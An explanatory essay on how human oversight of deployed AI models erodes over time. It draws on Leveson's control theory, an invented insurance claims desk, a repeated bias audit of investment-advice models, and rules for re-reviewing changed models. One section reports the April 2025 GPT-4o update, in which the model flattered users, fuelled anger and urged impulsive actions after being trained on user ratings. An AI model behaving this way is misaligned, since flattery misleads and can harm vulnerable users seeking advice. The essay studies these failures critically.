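An investigator usually starts with a loss and works backward through the events that led to it. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), points out that such a chain has no natural beginning. Investigators who want to assign blame tend to stop when they reach someone suitable. Leveson had analyzed recent aerospace accidents involving software, and most of the official reports stopped after blaming someone, usually the operators. People constantly depart from written procedures, so an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule. Leveson therefore finds it unsurprising that investigators attribute 70–80% of accidents to operator error.

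In 1995, for example, an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, in Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO". The computer selected a different radio beacon, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations of the mistake, each consistent with the facts. Two are errors by the crew, and the others concern the charts, the computer's design, the airline's training, the manufacturers and the lack of an international standard.

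An investigator at the claims desk would face the same choice. Suppose the insurer discovers that it has paid a false claim. The file contains a low score, a clerk's approval and photographs that the clerk never opened. The investigator will probably conclude, correctly, that the clerk broke the procedure, and will recommend more training. To identify the model's shift as a cause, the investigator would have to know which version scored the claim and what score the earlier version would have given it. The insurer may have recorded neither, and the supplier may have withdrawn the earlier version.

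A single wrong score is also poor evidence of drift, because the model made some errors from the beginning. Of the 48 errors that got through in the earlier example, 8 would have got through at launch. Each of the 48 files shows a wrong score that a clerk accepted, so an investigator with one file cannot tell whether drift played a part.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into layers that partly reflect this difficulty. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers look for drift across many cases, and a compliance layer enforces regulations and contracts. In the paper's hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while clinical safety officers monitor the model for drift. This arrangement makes sense if the two share their findings. But an incident report typically starts with a single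 case, while evidence of drift comes from aggregate figures, so a hospital that keeps the two kinds of information apart may investigate every misdiagnosis properly without ever connecting the cases.

### Asynchronous evolution

Leveson's theory, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program or a government agency. Every controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the thing it controls, and feedback to keep that model up to date. In a large system the controllers form a hierarchy, with rules and instructions passing down and information passing up. An accident can happen even when no part has broken, if a controller acts on a model that no longer matches reality.

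One way this happens is asynchronous evolution, a term Leveson takes from the researcher Jacques Leplat, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that relied on it do not. Somebody may have designed the change carefully but neglected its effects on other parts, or the part may have deteriorated. The Ariane 5 rocket, lost on its first flight, followed a different trajectory from Ariane 4 but kept the same software in its inertial reference system. The designers of early pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming. Doctors later began using pacemakers in children, which undermined the original safety analysis.

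The same analysis works for a rented model. The table applies it to the claims desk, with an invented regulator that relies on a yearly audit.

| | What they control | What they assume | How they might learn otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vendor's staff** | The model and the software around it | Customers test each version for their own use | Complaints and user ratings |
| **Insurer's managers** | Procedures, thresholds and staffing | The model errs on 4% of claims, and clerks open the photographs | A notice from the vendor, or a sample by independent experts |
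| **Clerks** | Decisions on single claims | The scores are reliable for small claims, and the supervisor will catch the rest | The eventual truth about a claim, which they seldom hear |
| **Regulator's staff** | Rules and audit requirements | The audited model and the written procedure are both in use | The next audit, or a scandal |

Suppose the auditor tests the model in January and finds it acceptable. In March the vendor replaces it with a version that makes fewer errors in the vendor's own tests, and sees no reason to warn anyone. The new version is worse at small claims. The insurer's managers keep the old procedure because they still have the old test results. The clerks go on trusting the scores for small claims, and by summer they have stopped opening most of those files. The managers don't know this, and neither does the vendor, which assumes that customers check the output. In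 December the regulator still has a valid audit and, like everyone else involved, has acted reasonably on information that is now out of date.

Delays make the problem worse. A vendor can replace a model in a day and clerks can change their habits within months, but this audit happens once a year, and Leveson notes that a new standard can take years. She says a common response to such delays is to delegate control to people close to the work, who get information sooner. At the claims desk, those people are the clerks, whose checks have weakened.

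Problems also arise where two controllers' responsibilities meet. Leplat studied an iron and steel plant where a signal between the blast furnace department and the transport department stopped working. Neither department repaired it, because each was waiting for the other to do so. A vendor and a customer can leave testing undone in the same way, and unlike the two departments, they have no common manager.

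The theory explains why a search for a faulty component or a guilty person can find neither. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, writes that a system can reach a high-risk state through a series of adaptations, without any particular decision to move it there. But the theory does not predict which assumption will fail, or when. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always find some part that changed while another did not, so a good fit with past accidents is only modest support for the theory.

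Leveson proposes writing down the assumptions behind a safety analysis and monitoring each one. At Moerdijk, this would have meant regularly checking whether the catalyst's composition had changed. Plants commonly count leaks instead, but she argues that leak counts would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades. The insurer could monitor its assumptions about the model's version, the share of files that clerks open, the size of the supervisor's sample, and which departments use the scores.

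Companies seldom do this, partly because a hazard study usually belongs to one company, while the assumptions in the table span four groups in three organizations. Nobody has authority over all of them. The insurer, for example, can't order its vendor to report every change. Leveson also concedes that her kind of analysis will probably be little use in lawsuits, because it doesn't assign blame to a person or group.

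There is also little evidence that Leveson's method works better than older ones. She says very few scientific comparisons exist. In the one she rates highest, a HAZOP team recommended 436 actions for a fertilizer plant but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. Engineers in aviation, defense and the car industry use her method widely, but it is less common in the process industry.

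### A bias audit repeated after a year

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and an employer can rely on the result for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target*, by Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich, tests how well such a result holds up over time. Facchini asked language models to act for a venture capital fund. Each model read a startup's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether and how much to invest.

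The founders differed only in university and in name, which signaled gender and origin. This gave 216 profiles, and a model judged each one 25 times per pitch. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers. The main measure was the premium for founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua over founders from three less famous universities. Facchini chose this premium because it is large enough to track, and does not claim that it is unfair.

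Only one of the four models from 2025, a pinned version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier a year later. When Facchini sent it identical prompts, its premium had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Five weeks later it was 0.38, so the fall is unlikely to be a one-day fluctuation. An advantage for founders with French names had disappeared.

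The fall in the premium is statistically significant if every call counts as a separate observation, but not under a stricter test that groups calls by founder name (p = 0.585 after correction for multiple tests). A joint test of all nine measured effects, also grouped by name, does find a change (p = 0.005). The evidence that the overall pattern of bias changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that any single effect did.

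Facchini interprets this as version drift, a change in how the provider delivers the same model, though the outputs are consistent with a swapped model too. The 2025 records also lack the name of the model that answered. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in a pinned version of GPT-4o during the second half of 2025, so some pinned versions may be more stable than others.

The other three models illustrate product drift. Providers had retired two of them, and the third was no longer available on the service Facchini had used. The successors still favored the famous universities, but the size or form of the bias differed. Among founders it funded, DeepSeek's old model gave those from famous universities €30,435 more than the others. Its successor gave them €9,403 more, but the gap in funding rates between the two groups grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who tracked only the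 amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by two-thirds. The two tests were a year apart, so other changes may explain some of the difference.

Every model favored the famous universities on the original pitch in all sixteen runs. In October 2026, Facchini gave six models six different pitches and found a clear premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from one OpenAI model.

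Facchini also read the public documents and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. The table lists the notice each company promises before withdrawing a generally available model.

| | Promised notice | Actual notice for a tested model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No withdrawal yet |
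| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Unclear, as only the removal date is public |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months |

None of these periods covers a year, and both providers that promised six months gave three. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The promises appear in documentation that the providers can edit, and no contract guarantees a stable model. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, but customers could not have known from the model's responses alone. The Silent Updates Scorecard found similar gaps in disclosure. Facchini was the only person who coded the documents, with help from a language model. Private contracts with large customers may be stricter.

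A yearly audit therefore shows only how one model identifier answered one set of prompts on the day of the test. In this study, the direction of the main bias would have been a good guide to the following year, but its size and form would not. The audit also doesn't assess the people who use the model. No investor acted on any of the 248,400 answers, so the result would be the same whether a fund's partners question every recommendation or have stopped reading them. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, which would cover vendor updates but not a change among the partners.

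### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A harmful change can pass a vendor's careful review. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

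Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, some of which tested its behavior, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of ordinary users in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

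OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model. Some of those who tested this update said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of them had explicit instructions to look for sycophancy. Holding back the update would have meant putting a few people's impressions ahead of good test results. OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

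OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

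The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on users' ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to pass. The testers' impressions were more independent, but they were not quantified.

According to OpenAI, people had also begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. A flattering answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a recipe. ChatGPT's users are not an organization, but their habits and the model had both changed in ways the tests didn't cover. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

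### What triggers a new review

Regulators have begun to specify when a change to a model requires a new review. The table compares American guidance for banks, the change control plans of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the European Union's AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| | Who has to act | What prompts a new review | Changes in users' own practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank guidance | The bank | A changed model, worse performance or an extended use | Covers extended use, but not weaker checking |
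| FDA plans | The device's manufacturer | A significant change outside the approved plan | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Mainly the system's provider | A "substantial modification" | Some users must update an impact assessment |

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to validate a model before first use, monitor it afterward, and consider repairing it if its performance deviates meaningfully from expectations. These principles also apply to vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider further analysis and review its existing controls. That advice would cover a department that borrowed another's scores. The guidance contains nothing about staff who check a model's output less carefully over time.

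The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that they will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a bank's language models, but the agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for those.

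In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will test it, and its likely benefits and risks. Management of change requires a clearly defined change, and the plan provides one when the manufacturer updates a model. But the plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to the device. If a hospital's doctors stop looking closely at the scans that a model has marked as normal, the plan does not call for a review.

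Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat its assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. As with the FDA's plans, a provider can avoid a new assessment by describing certain changes in advance. The provider must also monitor the system throughout its lifetime. But Facchini points out that the provider may have built the system on another company's general-purpose model, and finds no notice period in the Act for changes to that model. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them.

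The Act comes closest to covering organizational drift. It requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and Article 27 requires some organizations that use them to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. These organizations include public bodies, lenders that score credit, and companies that price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, and the organization must update it if it considers the description outdated. If reviewers at a hospital or lender began checking less, the duty to update would therefore arise only if the organization noticed. The invented insurer, which uses its model to screen claims for damaged cars and roofs, would probably fall outside all three sets of rules.
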